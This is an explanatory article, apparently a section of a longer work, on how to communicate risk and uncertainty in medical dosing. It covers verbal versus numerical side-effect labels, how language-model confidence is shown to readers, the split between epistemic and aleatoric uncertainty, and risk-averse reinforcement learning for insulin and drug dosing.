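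Even after reading a number, only 9% to 50% of people gave the correct probability in the trials that reported this. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the trials, which involved 120 patients taking statins. Those who read "common" put the risk at 34.2% on average, while those who read the actual figure, 2.5%, put it at 8.1%. Misreading may not fully explain these overestimates, since patients may have reasons to think their own risk is above average.

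Readers' risk estimates also vary less when the risk is given in numbers instead of words. *Association between Risk Communication Format and Perceived Risk of Adverse Events* describes an experiment on COVID-19 vaccination with 939 US adults. For fever, the average estimate was 41% from words and 15% from numbers. Even when a word gives roughly the right average, it can mislead many individual readers. For headache, the average estimates were close, at 45% from words and 41% from numbers, but the standard deviation was 29 points with words and 17 with numbers.

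The European guidelines now recommend giving the word and the number together. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* (Vromans, Pauws and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 141 Dutch cancer patients and survivors, who imagined being offered chemotherapy for colon cancer.

| Wording | Average estimate of own risk |
|---|---|
| "Common" | 67.5% |
| "Common", 10 out of 100 | 33.6% |
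| "Very common" | 74.9% |
| "Very common", 40 out of 100 | 53.7% |

In both cases, adding the number removed about three-fifths of the overestimate. Most participants had already experienced fatigue, one of the side effects in the scenario, so they may have had good reason to expect a higher risk for themselves. The experiment also included risks for people of the participant's sex and age with the same tumour stage, which is closer to what a neural network would provide. When stated only in words, these personal risks produced slightly higher estimates than general ones (70% versus 65% for "common"), but there was no such difference when numbers were included.

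Vromans and colleagues had no group that read numbers alone, so their results can't show whether the word did any harm. Yang and colleagues compared numbers with and without words in a trial with 339 participants. They report that adding the European labels to numerical bands raised the estimate for every side effect of the cancer drug paclitaxel that the trial assessed, four of them significantly. In a University of York statement, the researchers call the study well designed but note that it tested a single medicine and recruited online. *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions* found two studies comparing the combination with numbers alone, one with mixed results and one that found no effect. Adding a number to a verbal label clearly helps, but there is little reason to include the label when the number is already given.

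### The case for words

Andreadis and colleagues found that the share of patients who preferred words alone ranged from 5% to 53% across 12 groups. In ten of the groups, most people preferred numbers, alone or with words. A doctor can ask which a patient would like, but a preference for words does not make them more accurate.

A second argument is that a precise number can make an estimate look more certain than it is. The 23.6% calculated for patient B depends on clearance following a log-normal distribution with a spread of exactly 0.4. If the spread could be between 0.3 and 0.5, the chance of overdose at 75 mg/h could be between 17% and 28%. But writing "about 24%, and possibly anywhere from 17% to 28%" shows readers the size of this doubt, which a vague word would hide.

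Words are better for explaining why a number is doubtful. If a network learned from very few patients with failing kidneys, or from a hospital that measured concentrations differently, the software can state this in a sentence, and a doctor may know something that makes the problem more or less serious. Words can also be enough if the action doesn't depend on the exact probability. *Second opinion needed* argues that medical software should be able to say "I don't know" about a particular patient, so that doctors can gather more data or consult a colleague.

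Stating uncertainty in words can reduce trust more than stating it in numbers, although people may also fear that numbers will reduce trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports this result from four online experiments with 4,249 participants. Participants read a statistic such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some saw only the estimate of 1,484,000. Others also saw either a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence explaining that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

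Across the four experiments, the verbal statement lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, and the range lowered it by 0.15. Trust in the people who produced the number fell by 0.21 standard deviations with the verbal statement and did not change significantly with the range. Readers are right to trust a number less when it is uncertain, but the unemployment range extended only about 5% either side of the estimate, and readers could not tell from the verbal statement that the uncertainty was so small. In a further test with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, adding a range to the unemployment rate had no measurable effect on trust.

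These were public statistics, not predictions about the reader's own body. Other results are less reassuring. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a study of forecast COVID-19 deaths in which people who saw a range expressed less trust in scientists than those who saw a single number.

Readers also seem to notice that a range is there without taking in how wide it is, at least when they have nothing to compare it with. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the unemployment range, readers' sense of how uncertain the figure was hardly changed. A dosing program can use the width in a calculation, but a doctor or patient may need to be told what it means for the dose.

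### Language models and their confidence

A language model has internal probabilities, but an ordinary user sees only its text. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people can judge from that text whether an answer is correct. Each of 301 US adults read 40 answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o to exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the probability that the model assigned to its answer.

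The AUC measures how well each set of estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, but the estimates of people who read the models' usual explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. On the exam questions, readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

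In a second experiment, the models opened their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers were more confident when the opening was more confident and when the explanation was longer, but longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

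The participants' own answers to the exam questions did not improve, however. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, so recognising a doubtful answer did not help them find a better one. A doctor who doubts a dose can, for example, measure the drug's concentration or call a pharmacist. The three models are now old, and newer ones may word their answers differently, but readers are probably still swayed by length and tone.

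Matching the words to the model's confidence helps only as far as that confidence is informative. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) points out that even well-calibrated confidence may not show which answers are wrong. It cites a 2024 study in which one measure of confidence had an average AUC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks.

In the article's example, a model with well-calibrated confidence has to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. If 75 of its 100 answers were correct, it would give fewer than 40 answers in total. According to the article, most leading models instead answer nearly everything and make more errors.

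How confident a model sounds can depend on things unrelated to its accuracy. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports overconfidence when models answer in an "Expert" role, and confidence estimates that differ by race, gender and age. A hospital that tells a chatbot to answer as an expert pharmacologist might therefore get a more confident tone without a more accurate dose.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to dosing. Choosing a dose means weighing two risks, unlike answering an exam question with one correct answer. If a chatbot says it is 80% sure that 75 mg/h is right for patient B, the doctor still doesn't know the chance of exceeding 20 mg/L, because the 80% might refer to the arithmetic, the textbook recommendation or the patient's recovery. It would be safer to calculate the probabilities with a pharmacological model or a neural network and use the language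 model only to present them.

### A usable statement for patient B

*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* argues that medical prediction tools should show how uncertain each person's estimated risk is, because most give only a single figure and many were trained on data from too few patients. It adds that telling patients about this uncertainty is difficult and not always appropriate. *CURE-AI*, a conceptual framework from 2026, goes further and recommends that clinical software translate its uncertainty into an action, such as collecting missing data.

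Suppose patient B's concentration settles within 24 hours, and the network learned from 400 patients, of whom 12 had kidneys as weak as B's. A statement for the doctor could read:

> Of 100 intensive-care patients with similar age, weight and kidney function to this one, about 24 would have a concentration above 20 mg/L at 75 mg/h, and about 16 would have one below 10 mg/L. At 52 mg/h, about 5 would be above 20 mg/L and about 46 below 10 mg/L. These figures apply from 24 hours after the start of the infusion until someone changes the rate. The model was trained on only 12 patients with kidneys this weak, so the 24 could be from 17 to 28, and the 5 from 1 to 9. Measuring the concentration at 24 hours is recommended at either rate.

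The statement gives probabilities only as numbers, without a label such as "common" that might raise the reader's estimate. It uses words to describe the patients and the weakness of the evidence. It includes the risks of both overdose and underdose, since reporting only the risk of overdose would favour giving no drug.

It also gives the risk at each rate, not just the change between them. Büchter and colleagues describe a scare in Britain in 1995, when reports warned that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. The absolute increase was about 1.4 women in 10,000, but many women stopped taking the pill, which led to unwanted pregnancies and abortions. For patient B, "Lowering the rate cuts the risk of overdose by almost 80%" would also leave out the risk at each rate.

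The range of 1 to 9 in 100 includes the 5% cap, so the hospital has to decide beforehand whether the cap applies to the central estimate or to the top of the range. Applying it to the top would lower patient B's rate from 52 to 44 mg/h and raise the chance of too little drug from 46% to 63%.

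## Uncertainty that more data can remove, and uncertainty that it cannot

Measuring patient B's drug concentration after 24 hours may show almost exactly which infusion rate B needs, or it may hardly help, depending on why B's clearance is uncertain. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in outcomes that more data of the same kind would not remove. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two weather forecasters. One is very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, while the other's best estimate is 20%, based on little data.

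### Splitting the variance

For an ensemble, or for draws from a Bayesian network's posterior, the variance of the combined prediction is the sum of two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | W)] + Var(E[Y | W])

Here Y is the outcome and W is a set of network weights. The first term is the average variance within networks, which researchers treat as the aleatoric part. The second is the variance of the networks' means, which they treat as the epistemic part.

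Suppose three networks each predict a mean and a standard deviation for the natural logarithm of patient B's clearance. The table shows two ways their predictions could combine to give B's total spread of 0.4.

| | Networks disagree | Networks agree |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log clearance | 1.14, 1.61, 2.08 | 1.61, 1.61, 1.61 |
| Median clearance | 3.1, 5.0, 8.0 L/h | 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 L/h |
| Standard deviation within each network | 0.1 | 0.4 |
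| Average variance within networks | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Variance of the means | 0.147 | 0 |
| Total variance | 0.157 | 0.16 |
| Total standard deviation | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The 0.147 is (0.47² + 0² + 0.47²) / 3, since two of the three means lie 0.47 from the centre and the third lies at the centre. About 94% of the variance is epistemic when the networks disagree, and none of it is when they agree.

### A single dose

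Hüllermeier and Waegeman remark that when an agent is forced to decide, the source of its uncertainty "might actually be irrelevant". Under expected utility, the argument for this is short:

1. If the doctor knew which weights W were correct, each dose would have an average utility under those weights.
2. She doesn't know, so she averages these utilities over the possible weights.
3. Averaging within each network and then across networks gives the same result as averaging once over the combined predictive distribution.
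4. Two patients with the same predictive distribution therefore have the same best dose, whatever the source of the uncertainty.

For example, three networks may all predict a 24% chance of overdose, or they may predict 70%, 2% and 0%, which also average 24%. If an overdose scores −5, this risk lowers the expected score by 1.2 in either case.

The argument holds only if the whole distributions match, not just their variances. At 75 mg/h, the disagreeing networks in the table give an average overdose chance of 32% and the agreeing ones give 24%, although the total spread is 0.40 for both. The best dose may therefore differ, but only because the distributions have different shapes.

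It also assumes a risk-neutral doctor. A hospital may care about the source of the uncertainty even for single doses, because the same network errors affect all its patients. Suppose it gives 75 mg/h to 1,000 patients like B. If every network correctly predicts a 24% risk, about 240 patients will exceed 20 mg/L. If the networks predict 70%, 2% and 0%, and each is equally likely to be right, the number will be about 700, 20 or zero. The average is still 240, but a risk-averse hospital would want to avoid the possibility of 700.

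### What a blood level is worth

The source of the uncertainty matters much more when the doctor can measure, wait, hand the case to a colleague or change the dose later. Suppose that B has a stable clearance and the spread of 0.4 reflects ignorance of its value. Once the concentration has settled, dividing the infusion rate by the measured level gives an estimate of clearance. If that estimate has an error of about 10%, combining it with the prediction leaves a spread of

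1 / √(1/0.4² + 1/0.1²) = 0.097

or about 0.1. The doctor can then aim for 15 mg/L using the new estimate, and the chance of a concentration inside the window rises from 61% to 99.8%.

Now suppose that B's clearance varies from day to day around a known median of 5 L/h, and that one day's value does not help predict the next. The test measures B's clearance today, but B's chance of being inside the window tomorrow is still 61%. Most patients would fall between these extremes.

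| Share of the variance that is stable | Inside the window after one level | If B's long-run median were known exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 75% | 78% | 90% |
| 50% | 67% | 77% |
| 0% | 61% | 61% |

Even when three-quarters of the variance in clearance is stable, dosing from one measured drug level leaves more than a fifth of such patients outside the therapeutic window, because their clearance may have been unusual on the day of the measurement.

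To decide whether a test is worthwhile, the doctor can calculate its value of information:

value = average over results of (best expected utility given the result) − best expected utility without the test

Suppose each of five days of treatment is scored as before, with 1 for a level inside the window, 0 for below it and −5 for above it. Without a test, B's best rate is 47 mg/h, which has an expected score of 0.26 a day. If a test reduces the spread to 0.1, the best rate has an expected score of almost exactly 1 a day. The doctor could start at 47 mg/h and adjust the rate when the result arrives after one day. Or she could give only a small test dose, which avoids any risk of overdose but leaves B untreated for that day.

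| Expected score over five days | Clearance is stable | Clearance varies daily |
|---|---|---|
| 47 mg/h throughout, no test | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 47 mg/h on day one, then adjust to the level | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| Test dose on day one, then treat | 4.0 | 1.0 |

If clearance is stable, measuring the level gains 3.0 points when treatment starts at once, minus the cost of the test. Waiting for the result before treating gains 2.7 points over never measuring, but the untreated day might do more additional harm than that in a severe infection. The best option is to start treatment cautiously and then measure. If clearance varies daily, the test adds nothing, and waiting for it only loses a day of treatment.

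These totals assume that the harm on each day simply adds up. If it doesn't, the source of the uncertainty can matter over repeated doses even without any test. If B stayed on 75 mg/h for five days, a stable clearance would give a 24% chance of exceeding 20 mg/L on all five days, and otherwise on none. With daily variation, the chance would be 74% for at least one day but below 0.1% for all five. Stable clearance is therefore more dangerous if the drug's damage builds up over several days, and daily variation is more dangerous if a single high concentration can cause serious harm.

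### Separate weights for the two parts

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) introduced a risk criterion that penalises epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (2017), derived a risk objective from the same decomposition. Their Bayesian neural network has an extra random input that represents relevant but unrecorded facts. Uncertainty about the network's weights is epistemic, while the random input and the measurement noise produce the aleatoric uncertainty.

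They used the network for reinforcement learning from a fixed batch of recorded data. The network simulates how a system responds to a sequence of actions, and a second network learns a policy, a rule for choosing each action, that minimises

expected total cost + sum over time steps of √(β² × epistemic variance + γ² × aleatoric variance)

To estimate the two variances of the cost at each step, the program draws many sets of weights and simulates several sequences with each set. The variance of the average cost across sets is epistemic, and the average variance within a set is aleatoric. If β and γ are equal, the criterion becomes the usual penalty on the standard deviation.

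Unequal weights can change the choice between two actions that the ordinary penalty ranks equally. Suppose two doses have the same expected loss. Dose X has epistemic variance 9 and aleatoric variance 16, while dose Y has the reverse, so both have a total standard deviation of 5. With β = 2 and γ = 0, the penalty is 6 for X and 8 for Y. With β = 0 and γ = 2, it is 8 for X and 6 for Y.

Depeweg and colleagues tested the criterion on two simulators. On a benchmark that imitates industrial machinery, a policy trained without any penalty did badly on the actual simulator, because the learned model's cost predictions became increasingly inaccurate after about 20 steps. With β = 4 and γ = 0, the predictions were close to the actual costs, which were also lower. Higher values of β reduced the model's errors further but increased the average cost. Penalising aleatoric uncertainty worsened this trade-off,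 which was best at γ = 0. But on a wind turbine simulator, the best trade-offs came with γ = 7.5. They attribute this to turbulence, which strongly affects the average cost in the noisy states that a high γ avoids.

The opposite results show why one might want two weights, but also that there is no general rule for setting them. The researchers found the best values only by running the policies on the true simulator, and a hospital cannot test policies on patients this way. Expected utility does not justify two weights either, because it needs no penalty on either part of the uncertainty. The best reason for a separate β is that a program searching for the policy with the lowest predicted cost tends to find actions whose cost the model has underestimated, and such errors are most likely where the model has seen little data.

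The same work tested the split as a guide to collecting data. In three artificial problems, a program repeatedly chose new points to measure, either where epistemic uncertainty was highest or where total uncertainty was highest. After 150 rounds, the epistemic rule gave better predictions in two of the problems. In one of these, a simulated system with complicated noise, the average log-likelihood on test data was 1.18 with the epistemic rule and 0.57 with the total-uncertainty rule (higher is better). Choosing points by total uncertainty wastes measurements where outcomes are noisy but already well understood. In the third problem, the two rules did about equally well because both kinds of uncertainty were highest in the same places.

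### Problems with the split

Suppose the networks learned from thousands of patients, each with one recorded clearance and no earlier blood level among the inputs. Clearance among patients who resemble B has a spread of 0.4, so every well-trained network predicts that spread. Because their predictions match, the formula classifies all of B's uncertainty as aleatoric, whether each patient's clearance is stable or changes daily. A doctor who took "aleatoric" to mean "irreducible" would skip the blood test even when it could raise the chance of a correct dose to 99.8%.

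Whether uncertainty is labelled epistemic or aleatoric therefore depends on the inputs. *JUCAL* (2026) states that more training samples reduce epistemic uncertainty, while measuring more features for each sample reduces aleatoric uncertainty on average. B's blood level is a new feature. Adding a feature can also increase epistemic uncertainty, because the same number of samples then has to cover a larger space, as Fakour and colleagues illustrate. Depeweg (2019), in *Modeling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with Bayesian Neural Networks and Latent Variables*, gives a medical example, the first half of which comes from earlier work. A doctor who knows too little about a disease may consult a colleague or the literature. If the doctor knows the disease but has not observed enough about the patient, more diagnostic tests would help. Depeweg classes this second kind of uncertainty as aleatoric,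 although the doctor can reduce it.

*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) concludes that popular definitions of the two terms directly contradict each other. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves one such contradiction. Suppose nobody knows whether a second drug slows the clearance of the first, and no patient in the records took both. More records of the same kind will never settle the question, but data from a few patients who take both drugs could. The standard measure counts this uncertainty as epistemic, but the standard definition excludes it because it covers only uncertainty that more training data would remove. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can remove and a part that requires data from a different source. B's stable clearance resembles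 the second part, because revealing it takes a drug level from B rather than more records of other patients.

The usual measures have problems too. Many researchers use entropy instead of variance. For a yes-or-no outcome, entropy is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and 0 when the outcome is certain. These researchers measure epistemic uncertainty with mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) argues that mutual information should be highest when the model has no information about the probability, and proves that it isn't. Mutual information is only 0.28 bits if every overdose risk from 0 to 100% is equally likely, but 1 bit if the risk is known to be either exactly 0 or exactly 100%, with equal chances.

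These values make sense. If the risk is known to be either 0 or 100%, observing one patient settles which it is, whereas one patient reveals little when any risk is possible. Mutual information measures how much we would learn from the next observation, so it is useful for choosing what to measure but is a poor gauge of total ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues also object that the aleatoric estimate depends on what the model doesn't know. In the state of complete ignorance, the estimate is 0.72 bits, although the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

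In practice, the two estimates often rise and fall together. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) applied the entropy split to twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The rank correlation between the two estimates, which is 1 if they put the images in the same order, was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but the paper estimates that this accounts for at most 0.45. Pairing two unrelated estimators, one designed to detect unfamiliar images and the other an ordinary network's confidence, gave a correlation of only 0.15. It may therefore be possible to estimate the two uncertainties separately, though results on photographs may not carry over to drug levels.

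Disagreement between networks can also reflect how they were trained. Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks on a problem whose true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats of entropy. The ensemble's estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, as all the networks learned the same hedged prediction. In a linear model with too little data to determine the weights, the disagreement depended on how widely the random starting weights were spread. Practical ensembles fall between these two cases, so their errors may be less extreme.

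Bayesian neural networks can also split the uncertainty wrongly. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that the type Depeweg and colleagues used could do so under a common approximation, even when it fit its training data well. The weights and the random input can explain the same variation, so the data alone may not determine how much belongs to each. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, point out that uncertainty estimates can also leave out model bias. If every network in an ensemble is built on the false assumption that clearance rises in proportion to body weight, their predictions may agree closely and still be wrong.

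### Starting from the decision

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, propose replacing the distinction with quantities derived from the decision. They define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action:

uncertainty = minimum over actions a of E[loss(a, Y)]

This equals the variance if the action is to report a single number and the loss is the squared error. It equals the entropy if the action is to report a whole distribution and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. Neither measure is correct for every purpose, because people with different losses face different amounts of uncertainty.

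Under the nine-to-one loss, patient B's uncertainty, measured as the average loss at the best rate, is 43.6. If clearance is stable, measuring a blood level reduces this to 13.4 on average, an expected reduction of 30.2. If clearance varies daily, the reduction is zero. How much uncertainty can be removed therefore depends on both B's situation and the proposed test. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) similarly defines epistemic uncertainty as whatever uncertainty experiments can reduce, so the boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the equipment available.

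Bickford Smith and colleagues show that the loss, the learning method, and the policy for collecting more data determine the reducible part. They recommend estimating how much a realistic amount of new data, rather than an infinite amount, would reduce the uncertainty. When the learning method is exact Bayesian updating, this estimate equals the expected value of sample information, which decision theorists have used since at least 1961. Their proposal therefore generalizes the calculation for B's blood level. It could also help a developer decide whether to recruit more patients or to record more about each one.

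The calculation is only as accurate as the model that predicts the test results. Suppose the dosing software assumes that all of B's spread is stable. If only half of the variance is stable, the software will adjust the dose too much in response to the measured blood level, and B's chance of being inside the window the next day will be 61%, the same as without the test. If none of it is stable, the chance drops to 46%, which is worse than not testing.

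A hospital can estimate the stable share from past patients whose clearance it measured on two different days. If measurement error is small, the share is roughly the correlation between the two log clearances among patients with the same recorded features. A network trained on one level per patient cannot be used to estimate this share, however many patients it learns from. The correlation may be lower when the measurements are further apart, because a patient's kidneys can recover or fail in between, so an old level deserves less weight than a recent one.

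## Avoiding bad outcomes over a whole course of treatment

Patient B's next dose depends on a drug level measured after one day, so the doctor needs a rule for adjusting doses as well as a first dose. Researchers have studied such rules most closely for insulin. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin and have to replace it many times a day. Too little leaves blood glucose high, which damages organs over years. Too much causes low blood glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can make a person lose consciousness within an hour.

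### Reinforcement learning for repeated doses

In reinforcement learning, the program that learns such a rule is called an agent. *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* describes a simple set-up for insulin. The state is what the agent knows when it chooses, here the last five glucose readings. The action is the insulin infusion rate. The reward is a score for the result, where G is the glucose level in mg/dL:

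reward = −((G − 120) / 120)² if G is between 80 and 180, and −10 otherwise

The return is the sum of the rewards over the whole course, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. An ordinary agent looks for the policy with the highest average return.

A risk measure applied to the return can't distinguish between outcomes that the reward scores the same, so the choice of reward comes first. A reading of 150 scores −0.06, while readings of 190 and 40 both score −10, even though a reading of 40 can cause a seizure. Training an agent on this reward therefore gives it no incentive to choose 190 over 40.

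Injected insulin keeps working for hours, so the agent can't judge a dose by the next reading alone. Nor can it compare every possible sequence of doses. Ribba (2023), in *Reinforcement learning as an innovative model-based approach*, gives the example of the anaesthetic propofol. If a program decides every five seconds whether to give a dose, two minutes allow more than 16 million sequences. The Bellman equation, which Eastman, Przedborski and Kohandel (2021) apply to chemotherapy in *Reinforcement learning derived chemotherapeutic schedules for robust patient-specific therapy*, avoids this by working one step at a time:

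Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × average over next states s′ of [ maximum over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Q is the value of taking action a in state s, R is the immediate reward, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Once the agent has learned Q, it takes the action with the highest value in each state.

### A good average with a few bad results

Suppose stronger doses raise the return by 1 point for 95 of 100 patients and lower it by 15 points for the other five, who are unusually sensitive to insulin. The total return rises by 95 − 75 = 20 points, so an agent that maximises the average return and cannot tell the two groups apart gives everyone the stronger doses.

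A reported average can also hide harm to a few patients. *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested an insulin controller on ten simulated patients. On average, the patients' glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 3.8% of the time, just within the usual limit of 4%. The worst two patients averaged 11.0%, or about 2.6 hours a day, so the other eight averaged about 2%.

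### Learning the whole distribution of returns

A heavier penalty for low glucose may be enough to correct the agent's choice. If the hospital also wants to be risk-averse about the return, the agent needs more than the average return for each action. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution.

1. For each state and action, a neural network outputs several quantiles of the return. With five, they can be the 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% quantiles, each representing a fifth of the possible outcomes.
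2. The agent gives a dose and records the reward and the next state.
3. It finds the action it would choose in the next state, discounts that action's five quantiles and adds the reward to each. The results are the training targets.
4. Training moves the network's quantiles towards the targets, using the lopsided penalty for learning quantiles. Over many steps, the quantiles come to reflect how much the return varies.
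5. A risk-neutral agent chooses the action with the highest average over all its quantiles. A risk-averse agent averages only the lowest ones, which approximates the CVaR.

Suppose the network gives these quantiles for two doses of insulin before a meal:

| Quantile of the return | 4 units | 6 units |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −6 | −12 |
| 30% | −5 | −2 |
| 50% | −4 | −1 |
| 70% | −3 | −1 |
| 90% | −2 | 0 |
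| Average of all five | −4.0 | −3.2 |
| Average of the worst two (40%) | −5.5 | −7.0 |

The risk-neutral agent gives 6 units, and an agent that maximises the 40% CVaR gives 4. If the reward after the meal is −1 and the quantiles for the agent's next choice run from −6 to −2, as they do for 4 units, the undiscounted targets are −7, −6, −5, −4 and −3. Estimating a 5% CVaR would need at least twenty quantiles.

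*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* applies distributional learning to a period when glucose is hard to control. It cites a study in which only 15% of patients had appropriate glucose levels within the first day. The quantiles describe only aleatoric uncertainty, so all of them may be wrong for a dose the agent has rarely tried.

### Why the best plan changes after a good day

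Suppose 100 similar patients start a two-day course, and the doctor wants to minimise the average harm among the worst 20%. On the first day, ten patients have severely low glucose, which counts as 20 points of harm each. A specialist takes over their treatment, and they suffer no more harm. The other 90 are unharmed. On the second day, the doctor can give these 90 either a cautious dose, which causes each of them 3 points of harm from high glucose, or a full dose, which causes 8 points in five of them and none in the rest.

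| Average harm in the worst 20% | Cautious dose | Full dose |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 patients, before day one | (10 × 20 + 10 × 3) / 20 = 11.5 | (10 × 20 + 5 × 8) / 20 = 12.0 |
| The 90 patients, after a good day | 3.0 | (5 × 8) / 18 = 2.2 |

Before the course, the best plan is to give the cautious dose after a good day. After the good day, the full dose is better by the same rule, even though the doctor knew from the start that 90 patients would reach this point. Researchers call this reversal time inconsistency. At the start, the worst 20 patients include the ten with severe lows, so only the worst ten of the other 90 count. After the good day, the worst 18 of the 90 count. On the full dose, 13 of those 18 are unharmed, which lowers the group's average harm. A risk-neutral doctor would choose the full dose both times, because it has the lower average harm across all the patients being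 considered.

The original plan would also give the full dose to the ten patients with severe lows if they faced the same choice of doses with the same risks. They are among the worst 20 whatever happens next, so only their average harm matters, and that is lower with the full dose. Few doctors would want to be bolder after a severe low than after a good day. If a second low is more dangerous than the first, the harm scores have to include this, because CVaR does not account for it.

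### Risk over the whole course or at each step

An agent can avoid changing its plan partway through by choosing, at the start, the plan that minimises the CVaR of the whole course, and then keeping to it. This requires a running total of the harm so far. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) credits Bäuerle and Ott with introducing this total for CVaR in 2011. Their method builds on the threshold formula for CVaR. For a fixed threshold C, the agent minimises the average of max(0, total harm − C), which is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem once the state includes the running total. An outer search then finds the best C, which is 3 in the example because the cautious dose keeps the 90 patients exactly at the threshold, while the full dose puts five of them 5 points above it.

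Alternatively, the agent can apply CVaR anew each day to that day's harm plus the risk already calculated for the remaining days. This nested risk is consistent over time because the agent works backwards from the last day. But it is not the CVaR of the patient's total harm, and its caution can build up from day to day. Suppose that on each of five days there is an independent 4% chance of 10 points of harm. The 95% CVaR is 8 for each day, so the nested risk is 40. The CVaR of the five-day total is only about 13. The chance of the total reaching 40 points, which requires harm on at least four of the five days, is about 1 in 80,000.

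If a hospital cares about the patient's total harm and can make later doctors follow the original plan, it should measure risk over the whole course. Nested risk is easier to defend to a doctor who joins halfway through, but its risk level needs to be much milder. The simple distributional agent described above picks the action with the best CVaR from each step on and ignores earlier harm, which optimizes neither measure. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* that such a policy can fall short of the best one, but report that it typically still achieves a high CVaR.

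### A shortcut that gives the wrong policy

The running total can take any value, which makes exact calculation slow. In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed instead tracking the risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1. In the two-day example, the worst 20% of all patients consists of everyone who had a severe low and the worst 11% of those who had a good day. The level therefore rises from 20% to 100% after a severe low and falls to 11% after a good day. Many later algorithms used this method.

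*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that this dynamic program can select the wrong policy, however finely it divides the risk levels. In the paper's counterexample, the goal is to maximize the average return over the worst 50% of cases (the CVaR). Half of all cases start in a state that always returns 10. The other half start in a state that offers a choice between a certain 0 and a gamble that returns −50 with 40% probability and 100 with 60%. With the certain option, the worst half all return 0, so the CVaR is 0. With the gamble, the worst half is the 20% of cases at −50 and another 30% at 10, so the CVaR is −14. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the method computes 4.

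The flawed method does two steps in the wrong order. CVaR is the worst average over a set of altered probabilities, so the policy's action has to be fixed before finding the worst alteration. The flawed method instead finds the best action for each alteration and then takes the worst of those results. When the state with the choice has a probability of 60%, both actions average 4, and at any other probability at least one of them does better. The method therefore never returns a value below 4, although no single action guarantees an average of 4.

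Hau and colleagues show that the calculation is correct for evaluating a fixed policy, and that a similar method does find the best policy for value at risk. Methods that track the running total are unaffected. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the error to alterations at individual steps that do not fit together into one alteration of the whole course. They also construct a problem in which no single policy of this kind is best at every risk level, and recommend training a separate policy for each level. A dosing program with an adjustable level of caution would then need several policies.

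Other work has improved the running-total method. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) combines it with distributional learning and proves that the combined method can get as close as desired to the best CVaR. The original method learns slowly because its rewards are sparse, so *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) spreads the relevant information over the whole course. It proves that the new method converges, but tests it only on problems small enough to store in a table.

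### Experiments on simulated patients

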